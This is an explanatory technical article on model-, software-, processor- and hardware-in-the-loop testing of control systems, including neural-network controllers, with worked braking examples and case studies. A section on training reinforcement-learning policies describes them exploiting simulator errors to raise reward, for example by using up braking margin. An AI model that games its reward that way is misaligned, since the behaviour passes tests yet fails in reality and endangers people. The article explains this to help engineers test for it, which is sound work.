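# Model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop testing of AI decision systems

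## Control loops and the stages of in-the-loop testing

Model-in-the-loop (MIL) and software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing check a control system on a computer before anyone tries it in the physical world. In a MIL test, a model of the controller runs against a model of the thing it controls. In a SIL test, the actual controller code replaces the controller model, and everything else stays simulated. Engineers developed both methods for products with hand-designed controllers, such as engines, aircraft and electric motors. They now also apply them to cars, drones and robots that act on the output of a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data. Both methods are forms of X-in-the-loop testing, where X usually names the part that is no longer simulated.

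### The control loop

Every control system has a controller and a plant. The controller reads measurements and commands the actuators. The plant is the physical system being controlled, together with its surroundings. *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio, 2023) uses a car's cruise control as an example. The software reads the wheel encoders, computes a control action, and opens the throttle or applies the brakes. The car speeds up or slows down, the encoder readings change, and the software computes the next action from the new readings.

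Four quantities describe the loop. The reference *r* is what the plant should do, the state *x* is what it does, the measurement *y* is the sensors' reading of *x*, and the command *u* goes to the actuators. A control law *g* computes the command from the measurement and the reference, *u* = *g*(*y*, *r*). The physics of the plant, *f*, turns the command into a new state, the sensors measure that state, and *g* runs again.

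The requirements for such a system concern *x* and *r*, and rarely mention *u*. Mandrioli and colleagues give typical requirements for a motor that has to turn its shaft to a given angle. The shaft must eventually come to rest (stability), within 2 degrees of the reference angle (tracking). On a move from 50 to 70 degrees, it must be between 68 and 72 degrees within 10 seconds and stay there (settling time). These requirements don't specify the correct voltages, because whether 3 volts is the right output at some instant depends on how the shaft responds, which in turn depends on the earlier voltages. A tester who has only the controller can check that it computes *g* correctly, but has to close the loop to find out whether the shaft reaches the required angle.

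Faults also spread around the loop, which makes them hard to locate. Mandrioli and colleagues simulated a motor of this kind three times. With correct code, the shaft reached each new angle in about 1 second. In the second run, they altered one matrix-vector multiplication in the code that estimates the motor's state, to imitate a programmer's error. In the third, they used the correct code but executed it every 0.06 seconds instead of every 0.05, to imitate a badly configured circuit board. In both faulty runs the shaft still ended at the right angle, but it oscillated markedly on the way, and the oscillations looked alike. An engineer could not tell from these traces whether the fault was in the code or the hardware. Running the same code without the hardware would settle this, because the oscillation would persist only if the fault were in the code. This is the basic reason to have several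 test set-ups instead of one very realistic one.

All the runs just described were closed-loop tests, in which the system's outputs change the inputs it receives next. An open-loop test uses inputs that the system cannot change. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) rules for approving driver-assistance systems, gives playback of a recorded drive as an example. In a recording, the car ahead brakes at the same moment whatever the system under test does.

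Whether the loop is closed does not depend on how much of the set-up is real. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes "silent testing", in which an automated-driving system runs on its real hardware in the real world while a partial separation keeps its decisions from taking effect. The loop is therefore open even though nothing is simulated.

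### What is real at each stage

Every stage short of a full physical test replaces part of the loop with a model and assumes that the model behaves like the missing part in the respects that matter to the test. Mandrioli and colleagues set out these assumptions for MIL, SIL, hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) and tests on the real plant, but not for processor-in-the-loop (PIL) or vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL). The assumptions for those two stages follow from UNECE's definition of VIL and from the account of PIL in *How Do We Know Our System Will Actually Work?*, an article by MathWorks, which sells the Simulink modelling software.

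| Stage | Controller | Computing hardware | Plant | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL | Model | Absent or idealised | Model | The plant model is accurate. The controller model corresponds to the later implementation. |
| SIL | Actual code | Ordinary computer or emulator | Model | The plant model is accurate. The substitute hardware captures the relevant properties of the target, such as timing and instruction set. |
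| PIL | Actual code | Real processor board | Model that waits for the board between steps | The plant model is accurate. The waiting hides no timing fault that matters. |
| HIL | Actual code | Real | Model, normally running in real time | The plant model is accurate. The connection to the simulator does not disturb the hardware's inputs and outputs. |
| VIL | Actual code | Real | Real vehicle in partly simulated surroundings | The simulated surroundings, and the signals that carry them to the vehicle, match what a road would provide. |
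| Physical test | Actual code | Real | Real | None about models. The value of the test depends on the choice of test cases and how engineers evaluate them. |

MathWorks follows one example through the sequence, a battery pack whose controller sets the flow of coolant. At the MIL stage, the engineer checks whether the control law holds the pack at its set temperature and whether the fallback works when the temperature sensor drops out. For SIL, the engineer uses a tool to generate C code from the controller model, compiles it for a desktop computer and runs it against the same plant model. Any new discrepancy suggests a problem in the translation, such as rounding or a change of data type. For PIL, the code runs on the actual board, which may be too slow for the sampling rate that worked on the desktop. The simulation still pauses between steps until the board responds, so a late command does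 not disturb the simulated battery. For HIL, the plant model runs in real time, without those pauses, on a computer that exchanges voltages and bus messages with the board through physical connections, so a late command can affect the battery's simulated behavior.

The number of test stages a project needs depends partly on how fast its plant responds. A battery warms slowly, and MathWorks says PIL may be enough for a research prototype of its cooling system. A motor drive reacts too fast for a desktop simulation to keep up, so PIL stops being enough much earlier.

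Sources define HIL differently, so the boundaries between stages are not firm. MathWorks reserves the name for real-time tests with physical signals. Mandrioli and colleagues also include set-ups that read the hardware's memory through a debug port, or that halt the hardware every millisecond while the simulator computes the next sensor values. By MathWorks' description, the halting set-up looks more like PIL. In the wide sense, HIL is any test in which the code runs on the target hardware against a plant model, and PIL is a form of HIL that need not run in real time. *Review of Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* uses a still wider definition, in which some parts of the system are hardware, the rest are virtual, and information flows both ways. Under that definition, the hardware could be an engine and the controller could be virtual. The review calls the more traditional arrangement, a physical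 controller with a virtual plant, "controller-in-the-loop".

SIL covers a similar range. In its simplest form, the code runs on an ordinary computer, which shows whether it implements *g* correctly but not how long it would take on the product's processor. A more elaborate SIL test runs code compiled for that processor on an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, and so also tests how the code interacts with the operating system. Ansys' *What is Software-in-the-Loop (SiL) Testing?*, another vendor's guide, uses the term for any test of embedded code on a PC, with or without a simulated environment, including ordinary unit tests with no loop. The stricter definition, which requires a plant model, is the useful one for testing how a system behaves and not only whether a function returns the right number.

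In VIL testing, the vehicle is real but at least part of its surroundings is not. *From Code to Road* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In field-based VIL, the vehicle drives on a physical road or track. In testbench-based VIL, it stays in a laboratory, for example on a dynamometer, a machine that loads the wheels or powertrain as driving would. Laboratory tests take less space and can be repeated more exactly. UNECE also lists driver-in-the-loop tests, in which a person operates a driving simulator. These tests examine the interaction between the person and the automation, so they do not fit into the sequence from model to vehicle.

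The rows for MIL, SIL, PIL and HIL all list the assumption that the plant model is accurate. Running the same tests from MIL through HIL removes assumptions about the controller and its hardware one by one but never checks the plant model. If the model omits friction in the motor shaft, all four stages omit it. MathWorks counts reusing one plant model and one set of tests throughout as an advantage, because teams can then compare the results signal by signal. This reuse saves work, but agreement among the stages is then not evidence that the plant model is accurate.

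### How the stages arose

Engineers were testing real hardware against simulations long before MIL and SIL became standard steps before hardware testing. Aerospace had the strongest reasons to begin, because missiles do not normally survive their test flights and their makers wanted to do most of the testing in the laboratory. They mounted the guidance hardware on a flight motion simulator, a motorised frame that rotates it as flight would, and fed it artificial targets. *History of flight motion simulators used for hardware-in-the-loop testing* (Carter and Willis, 1998) reports systems with up to nine axes of rotation for testing infrared seekers, the devices that find a missile's target by its heat.

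The car industry adopted hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) simulation as computers became cheap enough. In 1993, *Hardware-in-the Loop Simulation as a Standard Approach* said that HIL "may become a standard tool" for developing automotive components, citing newly available low-cost hardware and easier software. Five years later, Isermann, Sinsel and Schaffnit, in *Modeling and Real-Time Simulation of Diesel Engines for Control Design*, described a HIL simulator that Daimler Benz and Darmstadt University of Technology were developing for the engine electronics of new Mercedes-Benz trucks. It simulated the diesel engine, turbocharger and vehicle in real time to save on expensive dynamometer runs and test drives.

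MIL and SIL in their present form are part of model-based design. Engineers build an executable diagram of the controller and the plant, test the two together, and use a program to generate the product's code from the controller model. The controller model is then both the design under test and the source of the code, so it is natural to run the same tests on the model and the code. TargetLink, dSPACE's code generator for Simulink diagrams, offers MIL, SIL and PIL as its three simulation modes. When engineers write the code by hand, there may be no controller model to test, and Ansys points out that SIL is then the first stage.

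Engineers commonly place the stages on a V-shaped diagram of the development process. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German paper on the design of automated vehicles, traces the diagram to software projects at NASA. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the common model in today's automotive industry. Engineers divide the product into subsystems and components down the left arm, then test the units, the subsystems and finally the complete product up the right arm. MIL fits low on the left arm, where there is a design but no code yet. SIL fits at the foot of the right arm, with PIL and HIL above it and whole-vehicle tests near the top.

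*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is an interview study of automated-driving testers at several companies. Eight interviewees described testing at the model, software, hardware and vehicle levels, but not always in strict sequence, since teams may return to an earlier environment when the software or the test situations change. A later stage may also miss faults that an earlier one finds. Mandrioli and colleagues planted faults in the software of a small drone and found no strict hierarchy among the test set-ups.

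### When the controller is a trained network

The stages were developed for controllers designed by hand. The model of such a controller is a set of equations, usually with a state machine that switches between operating modes. Engineers derive it from the requirements and a model of the plant, and they can use control theory to show in advance that the controller will meet the requirements, provided the plant model is accurate. A trained network is not derived this way, but the terms still apply once it is clear which artefact each one refers to.

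The trained network takes the place of the controller model and runs in a training framework, the software developers use to build and train networks, such as PyTorch. If the network's decisions control a simulated vehicle in this setup, the test is MIL.

For the product, developers usually export the network, converting it into a form that a leaner program, the inference code, can run. Other code prepares the network's inputs, for instance by cropping a camera image and putting its colour channels in the expected order. It also interprets the outputs, perhaps by turning a number between −1 and 1 into a steering angle and rejecting impossible values. The inference code and this surrounding code together are the software in software-in-the-loop testing. The test includes the surrounding code because a fault there changes the decisions just as a fault in the network would. For example, if it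 swaps the red and blue channels, even a flawless network will steer using the wrong image. PIL and HIL then run the same software on the processor that the product will use.

Published usage fits this scheme. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) classed their work on two systems as SIL. One was a wheeled robot, the Leo Rover, controlled by a neural network. They ran it in the Gazebo simulator, with the software components exchanging messages through the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robotics software. The other was a program that assigns lifts to waiting passengers with a genetic algorithm, which searches for good solutions by repeated variation and selection, so the term is not confined to systems that steer or fly. UNECE defines MIL and SIL without mentioning trained networks, so the mapping is a convention,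 and two kinds of system fit it poorly.

Some robots run their network inside the training framework even in service. Because the network is never exported and the framework is part of the product, a test of the network together with its surrounding code is already SIL. In other systems the network is only one component. For example, a team may test a learned obstacle detector in its training framework together with a compiled, hand-written path planner. Neither MIL nor SIL describes that test properly. UNECE recommends that manufacturers record the X-in-the-loop configuration for each release of their simulation tools, and for a mixed system a plain list of what was real and what was simulated is more informative than an abbreviation.

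The mapping also obscures a difference in what engineers learn from a MIL test. For a hand-designed controller, the test checks a result they have already derived on paper. They have no such result for a network trained on recorded data, so the first closed-loop run provides the first evidence of how the network behaves when its own decisions determine its next inputs.

### Ambiguous terms

"Model" is the most confusing term. In "model-in-the-loop", it mainly refers to the controller model, an executable description that code will later replace. A plant model is the simulation of the vehicle or motor. In machine learning, "the model" is the trained network, which itself goes into the product. A network can also serve as the plant model, because engineers derive plant models from physics, data, or both. A report that "the model failed in simulation" may therefore mean that the controller decided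 badly and needs fixing, or that the simulator misrepresented the car and needs correcting.

SiL usually stands for "software in the loop". ASAM, the standards body behind the OpenSCENARIO format for describing driving situations, expands it this way in its glossary, *Abbreviations*. Some papers on automated driving instead expand it as "simulation-in-the-loop" and use it for any run in which a driving system interacts with a simulator. That includes runs of a network still in its training framework, which are MIL tests by the definitions above because of the code being run.

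Machine-learning papers also use "model in the loop" to describe a way of collecting data. People write or label examples while a trained network responds to each one, and the researchers may keep the examples that the network gets wrong to train or test its successor. This loop has no plant or actuators, and it produces a dataset, whereas a MIL test evaluates a controller.

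## Testing the design with models alone

Engineers run MIL tests first because a design that is still a diagram is quick to change. *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fixing a fault at this stage costs 10 to 30 times less than fixing it later. Engineers write a requirement that a program can check, build the plant model, connect the controller model to it and run the loop. They then measure how well the run met the requirement and vary the conditions to look for one that fails.

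Matinnejad, Nejati and colleagues (2014), in *Search-Based Automated Testing of Continuous Controllers*, worked through these steps with engineers at Delphi, a car-parts supplier. Delphi's controller moved a flap that regulates the air pressure from a supercharger, a compressor that feeds the engine. The flap's position runs from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). The researchers reported that at most companies, an engineer tested such controllers by picking a few simulations from experience, running them and looking at the plots.

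### Turning a requirement into a number

A program cannot check a requirement such as "the flap should respond quickly and smoothly". Matinnejad and colleagues replaced it with four templates that contain times and distances. The flap must reach the commanded position by one deadline and stop oscillating by a second. Once it has come close to the target, it must not swing away by more than a set amount. It must also come within a set distance of the target by a third deadline. For Delphi's flap, the first two deadlines were both 0.8 seconds, and "close" meant within 0.05. The largest acceptable swing and the third deadline had no fixed values because they depend on each customer's hardware. The program could rank runs on those two requirements, but an engineer had to decide which runs failed.

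Ranking matters because a bare pass or fail gives a search nothing to follow. Take the motor from the previous section, whose shaft must be between 68 and 72 degrees from 10 seconds onwards. A shaft that strays to 70.1 degrees passes, and so does one that strays to 71.9, although the second run nearly failed. Engineers therefore compute the *robustness* of a run, a signed margin that is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it. For the shaft angle *p*, it is

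*ρ* = the minimum of 2 − |*p*(*t*) − 70| over all *t* ≥ 10 s.

If the worst reading after 10 seconds is 71.5 degrees, the robustness is 0.5 degrees; at 73 degrees, it is −1 degree.

Longer requirements follow the same pattern. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the standard definition of robustness for this notation. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. Suppose the shaft must come within 2 degrees of 70 at some point in the first 10 seconds and must never exceed 75. If it gets as close as 69.7 and peaks at 74.2, the margins are 1.7 and 0.8 degrees, so the robustness is 0.8. If one margin were in degrees and the other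 in volts, the smaller number would not necessarily mark the nearer failure, and the engineer would have to scale them first.

### Building the plant model and closing the loop

A plant model usually combines physical equations with measured data. *From Simulation to Reality*, a 2025 conference paper by Brun, Sergi and colleagues, models a motor that swings two hinged pendulums. The team took the masses and lengths from their design drawings and the equations of motion from a standard library, then tuned the friction in the joints until the simulated motion matched recordings. The motor and its electronics were too complicated to derive from first principles, so they trained a small neural network on torques measured at different speeds and voltages. Its average error was below 0.01 newton metres on measurements held back from training. But most of the measurements came from steady operation,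 so the network only approximated rapid changes in torque.

With the plant model in place, the usual first run is a step test, in which the reference jumps from one value to another. Matinnejad and colleagues ran a simulation in which the flap always started at zero and only the control loop could move it, so they gave each run two commands. The first moved the flap to the desired starting point and let it settle, and the second was the actual test. Without the first command, they could not have tested movements that start from a partly closed flap.

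A single step test shows stability, tracking error and settling time. To measure stability, Matinnejad and colleagues used the standard deviation of the readings late in the run, which is near zero once the flap has come to rest. The reading can settle long after it first enters the permitted band, because an oscillating shaft may carry it back out.

### Looking for the worst run

A good step response is evidence for only one pair of starting and target positions. Matinnejad and colleagues divided all such pairs for the flap into a grid of 100 squares and simulated at least 10 random pairs in each. This took 1,477 runs on average with their faster sampling method, or nearly 13 hours at 31 seconds a run. They shaded each square by its average score, with darker shades for worse scores, and the engineers chose dark squares where a fault could do damage, such as those in which the flap is almost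 closed. A program then started from the worst run in each chosen square, repeatedly made small changes to the two positions, and kept the changes that made the score worse.

The search produced 15 worst cases. Delphi's engineers judged nine of them to be violations, none of which their own MIL testing had found. In one, the flap overshot its target by about 0.2, compared with at most about 0.05 in manual testing. When the engineers repeated the nine on a HIL rig, three disappeared, which suggested that simplifications in the plant model had caused them. The other six recurred, but the engineers found no defect in the controller model and suspected its configuration settings. A violation in a MIL test is therefore a reason to investigate the plant model, the controller model and the configuration settings.

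A search that finds no violation is weaker evidence than one that does. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes experiments with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse step to escape a dead end. The researchers deliberately chose requirements for which repeated searches found a violation between 55% and 90% of the time. For a given requirement, up to 45% of searches therefore missed a violation that existed.

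Counting how many parts of the model the tests have exercised doesn't help much either. Kavak and colleagues planted 89 faults, one at a time, in a controller model from DUCO, a maker of ventilation systems. DUCO's tests exercised every decision and condition in that model but missed 16 of the faults. Some of the 16 may have no effect on the output, but someone has to check that by hand. In a larger model, the best single test detected 40.1% of the planted faults, and the other 20 tests raised that to only 41.0%.

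### An illustrative example: emergency braking

The numbers in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. A car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The controller commands full braking as soon as it detects the obstacle, the brakes respond after a delay, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². The requirement is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle, so the robustness is the distance left over:

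margin = *D* − *vτ* − *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *D* is the distance at first detection, *v* the speed, *τ* the delay and *a* the deceleration. In the MIL test, the delay is 0.3 seconds and the distance at first detection is 50 metres. The car travels 6 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, so it stops after 39.3 metres, with 10.7 metres to spare.

| Delay | First detection | Distance needed | Margin |
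|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 50 m | 39.3 m | 10.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 43.3 m | 6.7 m |
| 0.3 s | 40 m | 39.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 0.5 s | 40 m | 43.3 m | −3.3 m |

In the last row, the car travels 10 metres during the delay and has 30 metres left for braking. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 30), or about 6.3 m/s. Neither change alone causes a collision, so an engineer who varied one value at a time would have seen all three tests pass.

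The longer delay breaks the assumption that the controller model corresponds to the later implementation. The real processor might need an extra 0.2 seconds to run the software, but a MIL test has no real processor, so the simulated command arrives exactly when the engineer specified. The later detection breaks the assumption that the plant model is accurate, because that model includes the surroundings and what the sensors detect in them. Fog or a dark obstacle could cut the detection distance to 40 metres on a real road, but the simulation uses the 50 metres someone entered.

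Both values are inputs to the test, so more runs cannot reveal that they are wrong, but runs can show how far off they can be before the car crashes. With detection at 50 metres, the car still stops if the delay is at most 0.83 seconds. With detection at 40 metres, the limit falls to 0.33 seconds. Later stages can check the real values against these limits. PIL or HIL tests can measure the processor's share of the delay, but measuring the detection distance requires the real sensor.

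### What changes when the controller is trained

Most hand-designed controllers are short formulas. Mandrioli and colleagues cite an industrial survey in which 97% of controllers were of the PID type. A PID controller adds three terms, proportional to the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. An engineer can read the constant in each term and use control theory to predict what happens if it doubles. A small neural network with 21 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has about 5,600 adjustable numbers, and an engineer can't interpret any of them in this way. Bernardeschi, Cococcioni and Pagani (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network-Based Controllers in Closed Loop Systems with UPPAAL SMC*, give this as the reason traditional control theory does not suit such controllers.

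Safety limits may also be missing from the diagram. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compared 31 traditional controllers with 31 AI-enabled ones. Five of the AI-enabled controllers used fuzzy logic, which need not involve training, so the findings do not describe neural networks alone. In a traditional motor controller, a block in the diagram cuts off any command that would exceed the current limit, and a tester can find that block and try to overload it. Such blocks were largely absent from the AI-enabled models, although the practitioners surveyed expected to see them. The limit may exist only as a penalty during training, which discourages high currents without preventing them. Because there may be no block to inspect, testers have to make "the current never exceeds the limit" a requirement with its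 own robustness value.

### Training and testing in the same plant model

Developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning. The controller, called a *policy*, acts in a simulation, a formula scores the result, and the training program adjusts the policy's network to raise the score. Brun and colleagues trained their pendulum controller for 1.1 million simulated time steps. If an error in the plant model makes some behaviour score better than it would in reality, training tends to find and reinforce that behaviour. Researchers call this exploiting the simulator. A MIL test that uses the same plant model has the same error, so the behaviour passes.

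In the braking example, the hand-designed controller brakes at once and leaves 10.7 metres unused. A developer might instead train a policy in the same simulation, with a reward for short journeys and a penalty for collisions. Braking later would increase the reward, with no penalty until the margin reached zero. Training would therefore tend to use up the spare distance that would have protected the car from a slow processor or slippery road.

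*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) reports that a policy given direct control of a robotic fish's simulated motor commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. In the paper's words, "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The researchers then let the policy adjust only a few features of the swimming motion, so the simulated physics had to be accurate only for the motions those features could produce. That version worked on the physical fish without further training. The researchers never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, and they offer the general lesson as an interpretation that their experiments do not prove.

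Brun and colleagues' method worked with one pendulum but not with two. With one, their controller reached 95% of the maximum reward in the plant model and then balanced the real pendulum, even when someone pushed it. With two, a representative controller reached 86.5% in the model. On the real machine, such controllers could often swing the pendulums up but could not balance them. The researchers attribute the difficulty mainly to the machine's proportions and plan to rebuild it. The approximate motor model could also have contributed, and it is impossible to tell which explanation is right from a score produced with that model.

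A second, independently built plant model gives a more informative test. Singh (2026) tried this on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. The first plant model was a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. Singh trained walking policies inside many versions of this network and tested them in a hand-built physics simulation. Every version that Singh had trained from scratch produced policies that fell over or stood still. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the original developers' released model on data from the physics simulation. All 18 predicted that simulation's motion better than the released model did, over both one step and eight, yet 13 produced policies that failed.

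Good average predictions are therefore a poor guide to whether a plant model is safe to train in. The average covers the motions in the recorded data, but a policy may move the robot in ways the data barely include. In a secondary test, Singh ranked the plant models better by taking a policy already known to walk and running it in each one. Singh used no physical robot, so the study shows that two simulations disagreed but not which was closer to reality. That disagreement is still useful in a MIL test because it identifies a controller whose success depends on one particular model.

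Another remedy is to improve the plant model for the states the policy visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a windy, narrow passage. Data from random movement rarely covered the passage, so the learned simulator predicted the wind there badly. The method located the error and focused later rounds on that region until the predictions were accurate. This requires new data from the system itself, which is harder to collect from a car close to crashing than from a toy problem.

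Developers can also train a system without using the plant model. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about an hour using only its physical experience. A simulation would then be an independent check on the result. However, few products can be allowed to crash during training, whereas they built this robot to withstand falls and be easy to repair.

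### The racing-car study

An experiment by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), reported in *Case Study*, shows how much even an exhaustive check depends on the plant model. They trained neural networks to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through hallways with right-angled turns. The car's only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures the distance to obstacles with laser rays. The plant model combined simple steering equations with a geometric calculation of where each ray would hit a wall. Training rewarded the networks for staying clear of the walls and steering gently.

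The researchers then tried to prove the controllers safe in that plant model, using a program called Verisig. A simulation follows the car from one starting point, while Verisig calculates a region that contains every position the car could reach from a range of starting points. If no part of that region is too close to a wall, the car is safe from every starting point in the range, provided the plant model is accurate. The range was 20 centimetres wide, the drive lasted 7 seconds, and the car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

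Verisig completed the proof for 10 of the 12 controllers that used 21 rays. With 41 rays, it almost completed the proof for one of two controllers, and with 61 rays it completed neither proof. The real sensor produces 1,081 rays. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the time, and analysing the plant took the rest. These were the limits of the tools available in 2020.

The team next drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 controllers, in a hallway of the same dimensions as the simulated one. Of the 120 runs, 109 ended without a collision when most reflective surfaces were covered, but only 72 did when the surfaces were uncovered. A ray that bounces off a shiny surface does not return, and the LiDAR reads this as open space. The plant model did not include such rays. For rays that did return, more than 90% of the real readings were within 5 centimetres of the model's predictions.

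In the uncovered hallway, one controller with a completed proof crashed in all ten runs, while one without a proof was safe in eight of ten. In the covered hallway, the ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. These results show that the plant model was fairly accurate when few rays went missing. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway, but their counts do not show that verified controllers were safer than unverified ones.

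Once the researchers knew the cause, they reproduced it in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn and repeating the drives with four of the controllers. The two that had crashed most on the real car were now safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and the two that had done well were safe in 75% and 83%. The simulation could have included the fault from the start, but nobody had reason to add it before the real car crashed. The team also tried to train a controller that could cope with the missing rays, but did not succeed with the algorithms they had used.

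### Current methods for neural controllers

Recent work mostly replaces the proof with many well-chosen runs. Bernardeschi and colleagues connected PyTorch networks to UPPAAL SMC, a statistical model checker that simulates a system many times under random conditions to estimate how likely it is to meet a requirement. The tool runs the network without analysing its internals, so larger networks are less of an obstacle. The engineer gets a probability that depends on the simulated conditions instead of a guarantee for every starting position.

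Other methods direct the search for a failure. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes FalsifyAI, which its authors credit as the first tool of its kind for neural-network controllers. It makes small changes to an input to lower the robustness. If it finds no violation, it keeps the inputs that triggered new behaviour in the network and continues the search from them. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a substitute model to the system and uses it to calculate inputs that should cause a violation. An engineer has to replay those inputs on the original system because the substitute has errors.

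Research on proofs is still active, and tools that verify neural networks compete in an annual competition. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the size of the systems as a challenge. For reinforcement learning, it also lists the difficulty of describing the learning environment correctly and usefully. Faster tools would help with the 1,081 rays of the racing car's sensor, but they would not have revealed the effect of the hallway's shiny surfaces until someone changed the plant model to allow for missing rays.

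## Testing the compiled software against the model

Compiled code can behave differently from the controller model or trained network it came from because someone mistranslated a formula, chose too small a number format or connected two parts that use different units. In a SIL test, engineers check whether the code still meets the requirements and behaves like the original.

### Setting up the loop

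Engineers first compile the code for a desktop computer or an emulator. Mandrioli and colleagues used an open-source emulator, Renode, for the Crazyflie, the small drone in which they planted faults. They had to build the emulation of the drone's board themselves.

Even then, the code they tested differed slightly from the code that flies. The emulated board had no working camera, distance sensor or motors, so the researchers disabled the low-level code that reads those sensors, stopped the software from writing to the motors and skipped the calibration of the motion sensor. They also added a check for division by zero to the code that estimates the drone's position. Their SIL tests could not reveal faults in the disabled code, so a SIL result should come with a list of such changes.

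The next step is to connect the code to the plant model, which may need more detail than it had at the MIL stage. In the motor example, an engineer designing the control law might let the controller model set the shaft's acceleration directly. The real code outputs a voltage command, which the electronics turn into rapid pulses, so the plant model for SIL must include that conversion. The signals must also be in the units the real sensors use. Suppose a car's speed sensor reports metres per second but the code expects kilometres per hour. If an engineer adds a conversion to the connecting program to make the test run, it will hide a fault that the real car will have.

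The code and the simulated physics must also stay synchronized. In the Crazyflie tests, a script repeatedly simulated 1 millisecond of physics, passed the resulting sensor readings to the emulator, triggered the signal that the motion sensor sends when it has a new reading, and ran the emulator for 1 millisecond. The emulator's clock sometimes lagged, so the script kept the emulator running until the drone's operating system had counted the extra millisecond. Without this correction, the physics would have run ahead of the software, and the drone might have seemed slow to react for a reason unrelated to its code. Tasks that take their timing from anything other than the operating system's clock could still run at the wrong moment.

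The engineer then replays the MIL cases. Each run gives a robustness value for the requirement and a set of signals to compare with the MIL signals. Some code needs new cases because the controller model left it out. For instance, if engineers modelled a motor's position control and speed control separately, SIL is the first test of the code that switches between them.

### Comparing the signals

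A back-to-back test runs the same inputs through the model and the code and checks that the MIL and SIL signals agree within a tolerance. PikeTec's *Model-in-Loop Testing with TPT*, a guide to the company's testing tool, describes a signal-by-signal comparison that allows tolerances in both value and time. A time tolerance is useful when a signal jumps. If the code raises the motor voltage from 0 to 12 volts one time step later than the model does, the two signals differ by 12 volts during that step but match everywhere else. A value tolerance wide enough to accept this delay would also accept almost any other error in the voltage.

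The right value tolerance depends on the arithmetic. Fixed-point code stores a quantity as a whole number of small steps, such as hundredths of a degree. According to MathWorks' *Numerical Consistency of Model and Generated Code Simulation Results*, the model and the generated code should then agree bit for bit. Floating-point code stores digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and the order of additions can change the last digits. Small differences are therefore normal, and engineers have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. If a shaft must stop within 2 degrees of its target, a difference of 0.1 degrees is a twentieth of the allowance. The same difference could matter much more in a signal that switches something on when it crosses a threshold.

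Comparing the code with the model is harder in a closed loop. Once their outputs differ slightly, the simulated plant responds differently, and the two controllers no longer receive the same inputs. Feedback in a stable loop tends to correct such differences, so a real coding error may barely change the shaft angle. Near a switch between operating modes, however, a tiny difference can make the two runs diverge. To separate coding differences from the effects of feedback, engineers can record the controller's inputs during a MIL run and feed them to the code. This open-loop test shows whether the code computes the same outputs as the model, and the closed-loop test then shows whether any difference affects the plant.

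In *Model-based Development for Autonomous Driving Software Considering Parallelization*, Obi, Onozawa and colleagues (2025) used the open-loop form in reverse, checking models against existing code. They built Simulink models of three components of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. They recorded the messages entering and leaving the original components, replayed the inputs through the models and compared the outputs. Then they generated new code from the models and ran it on a small embedded computer. One component thins out a laser scan by picking points at random, so even correct code would fail a point-by-point comparison unless both versions made the same random choices.

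A mismatch can come from a flaw in the model rather than the code. With correct software, the Crazyflie oscillated slightly around its target position in the SIL test but not in the MIL test. The MIL set-up had left out the limited resolution of the drone's camera. The camera misses very small movements, so the controller corrects them late and all at once. The real drone oscillated too, so changing the code to match the overly idealised model would have been a mistake.

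If the model's control law is wrong, correctly generated code reproduces the error and still passes the comparison with the model. PikeTec's *back to back testing* notes that the test cases need not relate to any requirement, because the model supplies the expected values. A program can therefore generate many such cases, but they cannot show that the shaft reaches the right angle. Replaying the MIL cases with their requirements does test the angle.

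Engineers also cannot assume that a code generator works correctly. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) cites earlier research that compared the results of several code-generation processes for Simulink and reported 11 new bugs.

### What a desktop test catches and misses

A made-up example shows how a correct formula can become faulty code. Suppose the emergency-braking controller from the previous section has to calculate the braking distance itself, using the square of the speed. The code stores speed in hundredths of a metre per second, so 20 m/s becomes 2,000, and the square is 4,000,000. A signed 16-bit variable holds at most 32,767. If the program puts the square into such a variable, it typically keeps only the lowest 16 bits, which leaves 2,304. This represents 0.2304 m²/s² instead of 400. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the code then calculates a braking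 distance of 2 centimetres instead of 33.3 metres.

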